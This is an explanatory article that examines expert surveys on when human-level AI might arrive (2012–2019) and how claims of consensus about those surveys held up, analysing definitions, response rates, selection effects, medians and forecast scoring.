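# How well did claims of expert consensus about AI progress in the 2010s hold up?

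## What does it mean to say that AI experts agree, and how can the claim be checked?

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. The council wrote that experts in the private sector had reached a consensus that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades." It used "general AI" to mean a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Between 2014 and 2019 many papers, surveys, government reports and press articles made similar claims about whether AGI was possible, when it might come and how far researchers agreed.

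The council claimed both that experts in 2016 thought AGI was decades away and that it really was. Checking the first claim means asking the experts, in practice through a survey, while checking the second means waiting. Either claim could be true without the other. Experts may have agreed and been wrong, or the council may have misdescribed a divided field and still have given the right forecast. Müller and Bostrom (2016) kept the two questions apart in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where they reported on a poll that the council cited. They wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions.

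*Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), published by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on the same day as the White House report, described "continuing debate" about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. The two reports do not necessarily contradict each other, because people who disagree about whether AGI will arrive in forty years, in two hundred years or never all agree that it will not arrive in ten. Only the surveys can show whether expert opinion in 2016 was divided in this way.

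### Why people were asking

The interest in expert opinion followed a run of results that had surprised the experts. Most of them came from deep learning, which builds programs from many layers of simple connected units that learn from examples. People usually cite the 2012 round of ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses, and it made an error if none was right. A deep neural network from a University of Toronto team had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), called that year a turning point, and by 2014 almost every team was using the same type of network. By 2015 the best error rate was 3.5%, compared with about 5% for people.

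The Toronto result also shows that a view widely shared by experts can be wrong. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for deep learning, later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" such networks until 2012. They had an interest in telling the story that way, but the entry lists support their account. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and only one team did in 2012. A reporter could have accurately written in 2011 that vision researchers saw little promise in neural networks, even though the researchers were wrong.

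The ancient board game Go gave the wider public a more vivid case. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, widely considered the greatest player of the decade, 4–1, and more than 200 million people watched, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. Silver and Hassabis (2016), announcing the earlier win in *AlphaGo*, wrote that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat an elite professional, but they named no expert. The Los Angeles Times repeated a similar claim in *AlphaGo beats human Go champ in milestone for artificial intelligence* (2016), after AlphaGo had taken a decisive 3–0 lead in Seoul. Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) was still making the claim in *From games to biology and beyond*, now attributing the prediction to "many experts".

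The forecast of "at least another 10 years" was plainly wrong, but it is harder to establish whether experts had made it. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, guessed "maybe ten years" in 2014 but added that he did not like to make predictions. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who worked on game-playing programs, recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling people it would take until about 2035. These two forecasts make the claim believable, but they don't establish what experts in general expected, and DeepMind had good reason to prefer an account in which its program arrived early.

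Governments acted within weeks. The Commons committee opened its inquiry on 22 March 2016, a week after the match ended, but the reason it gave was that ministers had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. On 3 May the White House announced a series of public workshops (Fortune, 2016). Ed Felten, the official in charge, pointed to "a series of breakthroughs", as quoted in IAPP's *White House to commence artificial intelligence workshops*.

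Dates mattered to these officials because they affect how much work can be put off. President Obama told an interviewer that people would be able to see general intelligence coming over "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are". The remark appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that society would benefit from accurate ways of forecasting AI, and recommended repeating surveys of experts often enough to detect changes in opinion.

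*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 machine-learning researchers. According to NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017), 137 news stories had covered the paper by mid-November. Far more people therefore saw the headline figures than read the survey questions.

### What the surveys measured

Few of those questions used the term AGI. Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid words that respondents would connect with a particular camp, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that can do most human professions no worse than an ordinary person would. Grace and colleagues kept the term but required unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched typical workers in 80 professions out of 100 would meet the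 older definition but not the newer one. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set the threshold at doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. All else being equal, a stricter definition should produce later dates, so the forecasts from two surveys can differ by years even if their respondents agree.

A respondent's beliefs about timing can be pictured as a curve showing the probability that HLMI exists by each future year. Surveyors ask for a few points on this curve, in one of two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they name a probability and ask for the year ("By what year is there a 50% chance?"). In the fixed-years framing, they name a period and ask for the probability ("How likely is it within 25 years?"). Logically, the answers should agree, so someone who in 2016 answered "2041" to the first question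 should have answered "50%" to the second. Grace and colleagues found that their respondents' answers to the two framings did not match. Since they knew of no good evidence on which framing gives better forecasts, they averaged the two. They also fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and took the mean of all the curves to produce a single aggregate forecast.

A survey's result also depends on who answers. The response rate is the share of invited people who reply, which was about 21% (352 out of 1,634) for Grace and colleagues. A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, but its result will be skewed if the people who were asked, or who chose to answer, differ in opinion from the group they are meant to represent. This is called a selection effect. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers expect AGI by 2040. If 16 of those 20 reply and only 16 of the other 80 do, the survey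 will find that half of researchers expect AGI by 2040, when the true figure is a fifth. Its response rate would be 32%, slightly higher than the 31% that Müller and Bostrom achieved.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in the poll, calling its questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Refusals like this cause non-response bias when the people who stay away hold a distinctive view. If many sceptics refused, the poll's predicted dates will be too early. The choice of whom to invite can have the same effect. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), pointed out that only 29 of the poll's 170 respondents came from its list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

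### What "agree" can mean

Even when the right people have answered a clear question, their answers must be summarized before anyone can say that "experts agree", and the summary is mostly the median. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people say 2030, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2050, but the mean is 2078 because one late answer raises it. Müller and Bostrom found a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for the year when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%. The median suits these data because their form accepted any year up to 5000 and none in the past.

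A median doesn't show how much experts agree. If ten people all answer 2050, the median is 2050, and it is also 2050 if they answer 2025, 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050, 2050, 2075, 2100, 2200 and never. In the second group, only two people answered 2050, and another thinks the event will never happen. To tell the two groups apart, a reader needs a measure of spread, such as the range of the middle half of the answers, which runs from 2035 to 2100 in the second group.

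Readers also need to know how a survey counted people who answered "never". Müller and Bostrom left them out of their averages. That hardly matters for the date at which HLMI would be 50% likely, where 7 of the 170 respondents answered "never". For the 90% date, 28 did. If those 28 count as later than any year, the median moves from about the 71st earliest of the remaining 142 answers to about the 85th.

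"Experts agree that AGI is decades away" may therefore describe quite different findings. Most readers will probably take it to mean that nearly all experts think so, say 95 in 100. It may mean only that a majority does, such as 51 in 100. In 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, told the White House that "most AI researchers" were sceptical about superintelligent AI, which strictly means only more than half. Or it may mean that the median estimate is decades away. Müller and Bostrom's conclusion presents their survey's medians as "a view among experts" that machines will probably reach human ability by 2040–50, although half of their respondents thought the chance would not reach 50% until after 2040.

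The scattered group of ten shows how much these readings can differ. Its median answer is 34 years after 2016, and seven of the ten expect to wait more than twenty years. Both the median and the majority fit "decades", but three in ten people disagree, and nobody would call that a consensus. For a claim of the form "not for at least decades", the share of early answers matters much more than the median.

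Probabilities make claims of agreement harder to check. The aggregate forecast of Grace and colleagues gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. A researcher who accepted those odds could honestly tell a journalist that HLMI was probably decades away. If the journalist left out "probably", readers would not learn of the 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. An average of probabilities can also differ from every individual's view. If five people are certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and five are certain that it will not arrive before 2100, their average probability that AGI has arrived would be 50% from 2030 to 2100, although none of them holds that view.

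### Scoring a forecast

An accurate report of what experts think is only as useful as the experts' foresight, and there were reasons at the time to doubt that foresight. Grace and colleagues cited a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. The National Science and Technology Council noted a review in which technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. But Grace and colleagues also pointed to the regular long-run progress of fields such as computer hardware, and to evidence that pooled forecasts are much better than a random individual's.

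Some predictions are easier to check against events than others. "Not for at least decades", said in 2016, could be proved wrong on any day before 2036 but can't be confirmed until then. "A 50% chance by 2040" is even harder to check because it is compatible with either outcome. A single event can never show that a probability was right, so checking one requires many forecasts and two ways of scoring them.

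Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven occur, the forecaster is well calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

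Both measures are useful because well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose that 16 of 32 events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but gave no indication of which ones to expect. Another, who gave 80% to the 16 that happened and 20% to the rest, was too cautious and so less well calibrated, but the forecasts were much more useful and have a Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the first forecaster.

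The arrival of AGI is a single event, so it will never provide enough outcomes for this sort of scoring, but narrower questions can. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones, which were specific tasks such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee. The aggregate forecasts gave 20 of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, that is, by 2026.

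## What did AI researchers say in the surveys of 2012 to 2019?

Most of the evidence about expert opinion on AGI in the 2010s comes from six surveys. Two small conference polls came before them. Müller and Bostrom report that 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median of 2040 for an even chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence among 35 people at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but warned that they had polled "an already self-selected group".

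### The 2012–13 Oxford poll

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They first invited the 88 participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki. Most did no technical work, and 43 answered. In December they invited the 111 people who had just attended two linked AGI conferences in Oxford, and 72 answered. The following spring they invited about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a body for published researchers, and 26 answered. Finally, they invited the 100 most-cited living authors in the field, and 29 answered. In total, they received 170 answers from 549 invitations. The number of people was slightly smaller, because anyone who belonged to two groups answered once but was counted twice.

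For the main question, respondents had to assume that science would continue without a major disruption and name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For the 50% chance, the median was also 2040 among the AGI conference-goers alone, but 2048 or 2050 in each of the other three groups.

Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI's arrival, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Respondents had to assume that HLMI had arrived, even if they thought it impossible. The thirty-year median ranged from 50% among the most-cited authors to 90% among participants at the AGI conferences.

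For the question on harm, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad", which was described on the form as "existential catastrophe". Müller and Bostrom added the last two to get 31%, which they described in their abstract as "about one in three". The same sum was 21% among the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom reported medians for the other questions but means for this one, so a few extreme answers may have raised the 18%.

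Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, so that respondents would think about what it involves before giving dates. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked from a list. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%. Artificial neural networks came fourth, at 39.6%, in the months after the 2012 ImageNet result. Although 17.8% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", only 4.1% answered "never" for the 50% date, so some respondents apparently gave a year for HLMI after saying that no method would ever contribute to it.

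### Two polls in 2016

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to know whether researchers outside the AGI community would be more cautious than the Oxford respondents. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question form on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to the field. Eighty (41%) answered. They included Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, according to Toby Walsh in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

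Etzioni asked the fellows about superintelligence, not HLMI. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a page in AI Impacts' collection of AI forecasts, gives the exact wording. Etzioni used a definition from Bostrom's book on superintelligence, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" such an intellect. None of the 80 fellows chose "in the next 10 years". Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

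These answers reveal little about when the fellows expected human-level machines. A fellow who expected HLMI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2045 would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected neither before 2300. The form also had no place for probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a fellow who ticked that box thought an earlier date was very unlikely or only somewhat unlikely.

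The answers don't conflict with the Oxford medians either. Someone who gave HLMI an even chance by 2040, and expected superintelligence some years after that, would also have ticked "more than 25 years". The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had ticked that box himself in the fellows poll. They also pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger, although the headline on his article about the poll was that experts saw no threat.

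The fellows' "never" answers are harder to reconcile with the Oxford results. A quarter of the fellows answered "never", against 4.1% of the Oxford respondents when asked about an even chance of HLMI and 16.5% when asked about a 90% chance. The higher bar in Etzioni's question could explain some of that difference. But "never" was also a common answer at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, where 50 of 123 people said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to unpublished results that Müller and Bostrom obtained. Walsh thought the fellows poll and the Oxford poll looked similar if the fellows' answers were read as dates for a 90% chance, but found Etzioni's question too ambiguous to support much more than that.

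Grace and colleagues ran the decade's best-known survey a few weeks later, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Their 352 respondents, about a fifth of those invited, had all published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Each was paid to answer a random selection of the questions, which took about 12 minutes. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, the definition of HLMI came with instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

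The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. A smaller group of respondents instead estimated when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their aggregate forecast gave this a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by about 2138.

The date for full automation cannot sensibly be later than the date for HLMI. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the forecast for full automation is 2138, 77 years after the 2061 forecast for HLMI. The plain medians show the same pattern, at 40 years for HLMI and 90 for full automation according to AI Impacts, so curve fitting doesn't explain the gap. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But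 the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the two dates can't both be a fair summary of those views.

Respondents gave a median chance of 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 50% that this would happen within thirty years. The Oxford poll's overall figure for thirty years was much higher, at 75%, but the most-cited authors it surveyed also answered 50%. On the long-run outcome for humanity, the medians were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of the last. That 5% is not directly comparable with the Oxford poll's 18%, which is a mean rather than a median.

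Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. Half thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

AI Impacts found that more than half of respondents thought their views on the timing of HLMI differed "not much" from those of "the typical AI researcher". Their predictions varied widely. A researcher with this impression could have told a journalist in good faith that the field agreed on his or her own predicted date.

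### The surveys of 2017 to 2019

Walsh's survey, which ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017, was mainly about jobs. Respondents marked which of 70 occupations they thought were at risk of automation within two decades. The 200 AI specialists, who were authors from two leading conferences, marked 31 on average, and 101 robotics specialists marked 29. A third group, 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site written by academics, marked about 37. These readers had followed a link in an article about a poker-playing program.

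In the final question, Walsh asked about HLMI, using the Oxford definition and the same three probabilities. The AI specialists' medians were 2035 for a 10% chance, 2061 for 50% and 2109 for 90%. The robotics specialists' medians were 2033, 2065 and 2118. The last dated option on the form was 2100, so the 2109 and 2118 figures depend on an assumption about the people who ticked "after 2100", and only their rough position in the next century is meaningful. The readers expected HLMI much sooner, with medians of 2026, 2039 and 2060.

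Walsh's AI specialists gave a 50% date 21 years later than the Oxford poll's median of 2040, even though both surveys used the same definition and AI had made conspicuous progress in the four years between them. Of Walsh's groups, the general readers came closest to the Oxford median.

Walsh's dates look much more like those of Grace and colleagues, who took this as a sign that experts outside machine learning shared their respondents' views. They described Walsh's question as almost identical to their own, but Walsh had used the less demanding Oxford definition. If both groups named about the same year, Walsh's specialists expected slower progress, because they thought an easier goal would take just as long.

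The next survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), asked about shares of "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, rather than about professions or "every task". Under this measure, a system could do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The questions did not mention AGI or related concepts. In the summer of 2018, the researchers approached people at random at three conferences: ICML and the broader IJCAI in Stockholm, and a meeting on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people completed the survey.

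The first question was how much of this work AI could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time of the survey, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Answers spanned the whole range of percentages, and because of this disagreement, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw little value in the medians as quantitative forecasts.

They then asked for dates, both for many specialised systems that together cover the work and for a single "broadly capable" algorithm that can do it all. The median respondent gave an even chance that specialised systems could do half of all paid tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. For a single broadly capable algorithm, the corresponding forecasts were 32.5 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. Fifteen people gave answers amounting to "never" for the 99% thresholds.

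Within one group of respondents, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the expected wait for specialised systems from 25 years to 50. This suggests that the difference between "most human professions" and "every task" may also greatly affect forecasts, which makes the agreement between Walsh's dates and those of Grace and colleagues more puzzling.

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports the last survey of the decade, led by Baobao Zhang, who had also worked on the 2016 survey. Between September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 researchers who had papers at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). In March 2020 they sent some people a corrected form because a technical error had removed several questions. In total, 524 people (20%) answered, but 214 of them skipped the forecasting questions. After a few more exclusions, 296 remained. The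 headline forecast comes from the 289 of them who gave usable dates for HLMI, about 11% of the people invited.

That forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. To compare it with the 2016 survey, Zhang's team reanalysed the older answers by their own method, which takes the median of the parameters that describe each person's curve instead of the mean of the curves. This gave 2058 for the 2016 survey, and they found no significant difference between the two surveys. The 2016 survey now has three dates: 2061 from the original averaging, 2058 from the new method, and 2057 from the plain median of those who answered in the fixed-probabilities framing. The choice of summary can easily account for differences of three or four years between surveys.

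The near-identical dates hide one change: Zhang's team had set a lower bar for HLMI, which should have brought the date closer.

For one group, the team kept the original definition of HLMI. They wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. They could match both sets of answers for 49 people. As a group, these 49 put the 50% date at 2062 in 2016 and at 2076 three years later. If they had kept to their first forecast, the expected wait would have fallen from 46 years to 43, but it rose to 57. With only 49 people, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant and could be chance. Still, the answers don't suggest that three years of AI progress had led these researchers to expect HLMI sooner, even though the newly surveyed researchers gave earlier dates than the 2016 survey had for most of the specific tasks on the list.

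Opinions about the outcome had hardly changed since 2016 either. Respondents' median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad".

### Decades ahead, with a one-in-ten chance much sooner

In every survey, the median date for a machine of roughly human-level ability was at least 25 years away. The Oxford poll's median was 27 or 28 years away at the time, and most later medians were more than 40 years away. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys going back to 1972 and likewise found no aggregate date earlier than 2030. The published dates moved later over a decade that began with ImageNet and included AlphaGo. Zhang and colleagues noted that most dates in the whole set fell between 2035 and 2050, but most since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070.

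The surveys support "decades away" as a description of the middle answer. They do not support the 2016 White House report's phrase "not for at least decades", because the dates given for a 10% chance were much sooner. Those dates were about a decade away in the Oxford poll and the 2016 researcher survey, and 16 and 18 years away for Walsh's two groups of specialists.

In every survey that asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, respondents gave more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, but still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above zero. Short reports of these surveys tended to leave this out.

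The surveys' dates for a 50% chance of something like high-level machine intelligence range from 2040 to 2076, and the date for full automation of labour is later still, in the 2130s. Differences in definition don't explain the order of the dates. Müller and Bostrom got the earliest date, while Walsh used the same definition and got one of the later ones. Grace and colleagues used the strictest definition but got almost the same year as Walsh did with his lenient one. Something besides the difficulty of the event must have contributed to the differences, such as who answered or how the surveyors asked the question.

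For the 2016 and 2018 surveys, the calendar years in the table are the survey year plus the forecast number of years. A dash means that the headline results do not include that figure.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549, in four groups | HLMI: most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
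| Etzioni's fellows poll, March 2016, from AI Impacts | 80 of 193 AAAI Fellows | Superintelligence | – | No probabilities; middle answer "more than 25 years" (after 2041) | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 machine-learning authors | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | A subset of the same 352 | Full automation of labour | 2036 | 2138 | – |
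| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI specialists | HLMI, as in the Oxford poll | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 101 robotics specialists | HLMI, as in the Oxford poll | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 of 406 conference attendees | One system able to do 90% of paid tasks | 2033 | 2050–51 | 2078 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | The same 164 | One system able to do 99% of paid tasks | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |
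| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 machine-learning authors (289 used) | HLMI: more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | – | 2060 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 49 people who had also answered in 2016 | HLMI, as in the 2016 researcher survey | – | 2076 (2062 when first asked) | – |

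## Were the people who answered typical of AI researchers?

The Oxford poll, which had the earliest dates of the surveys, also had the most unusual mix of respondents. Attendees of two AGI conferences gave 72 of its 170 answers, or 42%, although they made up a fifth of the people invited. Their response rate was 65%, compared with 49% for the philosophy conference, 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek AI association.

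Müller and Bostrom thought the response rates reflected how well people knew them. They had organised or hosted both AGI conferences, announced the poll there and sent it out about ten days later. They assumed most people in the Greek association and on the most-cited list had never heard of them. But the AGI attendees also held different views from other researchers. Müller and Bostrom described the people who wanted to pursue general AI directly as "a small minority". In the question on research approaches, 46% of the AGI attendees chose whole brain emulation (reproducing the workings of a brain in software), compared with none of the most-cited authors.

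### The Oxford poll without the AGI conferences

Müller and Bostrom did not publish combined figures for the other three groups, but their tables allow a close estimate. A combined median always lies between the lowest and highest of the groups' separate medians, so the last row below gives a range for each median. The figures for harm are means, so the row gives a single number for them, which is their average weighted by group size.

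| Group | Answered | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Philosophy conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
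| All four groups | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |
| All except the AGI conferences | 98 of about 438 | 2020–24 | 2048–50 | 2070–93 | 50–60% | about 27% |

Without the AGI attendees, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI moves from 2040 to between 2048 and 2050. The attendees gave fewer than half of the answers, yet the median of the whole poll was the same as theirs, probably because people like round numbers. If many respondents in every group chose 2040 or 2050, a moderate change in the mix of groups can move the median from one to the other. The difference between the groups is also less certain than the medians suggest, since the mean date was 2072 among the 29 most-cited authors and 2073 among the AGI attendees.

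The date for a 10% chance of HLMI hardly depends on the AGI attendees, since it was 2024 among the most-cited authors and 2020 in the Greek association. A critic could fairly dismiss 2040 as an enthusiasts' date, but not the poll's finding that the typical respondent saw a 10% chance of HLMI within about a decade.

The effect is larger for superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expected it less than 30 years after HLMI. The pooled median probability of 75% supports that, but the median among the most-cited authors was 50%, so the typical member of that group thought superintelligence within that time was as likely as not.

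Including the AGI attendees had less effect on the result about harm. Without them, the combined probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome falls only from 31% to about 27%, because the participants in the philosophy conference were nearly as worried. According to Müller and Bostrom, that group was often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Opinion differed mainly between these two groups, which Müller and Bostrom called "theoretical", and the two "technical" groups, the Greek association and the most-cited authors. The technical groups together put the probability of bad outcomes at about 20%. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 6% and 8%, compared with 18% and 24% in the theoretical groups.

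Müller and Bostrom's paper gives the most-cited authors' median as 2050, but AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary that credits its figures to Bostrom's 2014 book, lists it as 2040. All three dates the summary lists for this group are identical to those for the four groups combined. Its readers therefore could not have noticed that the most-cited authors gave a later date than the AGI attendees.

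### People who refused

Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in the poll. He thought that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided".

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether other non-respondents were sceptics too. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited list, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two most-cited authors were anything but sceptical: their dates for a 50% chance averaged 2025, a quarter of a century before their group's median. The person from the philosophy conference gave a date decades after that group's median. (The paper's comparisons imply 2083 in one place and 2103 in another.)

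Müller and Bostrom found "no support" for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they warned that the sample was too small for confidence. It also had a selection effect, because 25 of the 28 non-respondents sampled still did not answer, and anyone who objected as strongly as Dreyfus would probably have been among them.

Of the 100 most-cited authors, 29 answered, and about half of those gave 2050 or an earlier year. The true share among all 100 could therefore be anywhere from about 15%, if none of the other 71 would have given such a year, to about 85%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but three extra answers do little to narrow the range. Müller and Bostrom had told the most-cited authors in their invitation that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

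Müller and Bostrom's decision to leave out the "never" answers also made the poll's dates too early, but it hardly affects the 50% date.

### Choosing whom to ask

Nobody keeps a list of all AI experts, so each surveyor had to choose a group to represent them. Even a perfect response rate would not have settled whether that was the right group. Etzioni chose elected fellows, Grace and colleagues chose authors at two machine learning conferences, and Walsh included robotics researchers. Of the 170 people who answered the Oxford poll, 107 had computer science as their main discipline, 20 were philosophers, and 14 were psychologists or cognitive scientists.

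Selection may also start when people choose a career. A student who expects human-level AI within a few decades has more reason to go into AI than one who thinks it impossible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey on the prospect of conscious computers in which respondents had to guess their peers' answers. One expected specialists in the subject to give higher probabilities because they were self-selected. Another thought that the social scientists who took the survey would be less sceptical than those who did not.

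The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues provides the cleanest comparison of AGI researchers with others, because it asked people at three conferences the same questions in the same summer. After adjusting for respondents' jobs, regions and sex, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of the Prague meeting on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI conference, expected to wait about half as long as the others for a single system able to do 90% or 99% of paid tasks. They were also more certain, with about half as many years between their 10% and 90% dates. For specialised systems able to do half of all paid tasks, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

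The paper's own counts show that the Prague attendees were less likely to complete the survey than people at the other two conferences, although its text says they were more likely. Forty-five of the 120 people approached in Prague finished it (37.5%), compared with 119 of 286 at the other two (42%). So the early dates probably came from the kind of person who attends such a meeting, not from a greater eagerness to reply.

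The choice between mainstream conferences seems to matter much less. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the 2016 survey in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, inviting authors from six venues instead of two. The 50% date for HLMI differed by only about three months between authors from the original two conferences and those who had published only in the four new venues.

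In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh wrote that he had suspected AGI researchers were "predisposed" to expect HLMI early, and he expected other specialists to be more cautious. They were, but the AGI attendees at the Oxford poll account for only eight to ten of the 21 years between that poll's date and the one given by Walsh's AI specialists. Some of the remaining difference may come from how Walsh asked the question, and some from who answered him, which is hard to judge because he reported no response rates. He sent questionnaires to robotics specialists until at least 100 had replied.

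### Experts and interested readers

Walsh's comparison with non-experts is some evidence against the theory that optimists become AI researchers. If the theory were right, researchers should expect faster progress than people outside the field, but Walsh found the opposite. The non-experts, who were readers of The Conversation, put a 50% chance of HLMI more than two decades earlier than either group of specialists did, and a 90% chance about half a century earlier. They also thought more occupations were at risk, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Walsh concluded that researchers might need to dampen public expectations about the speed of progress.

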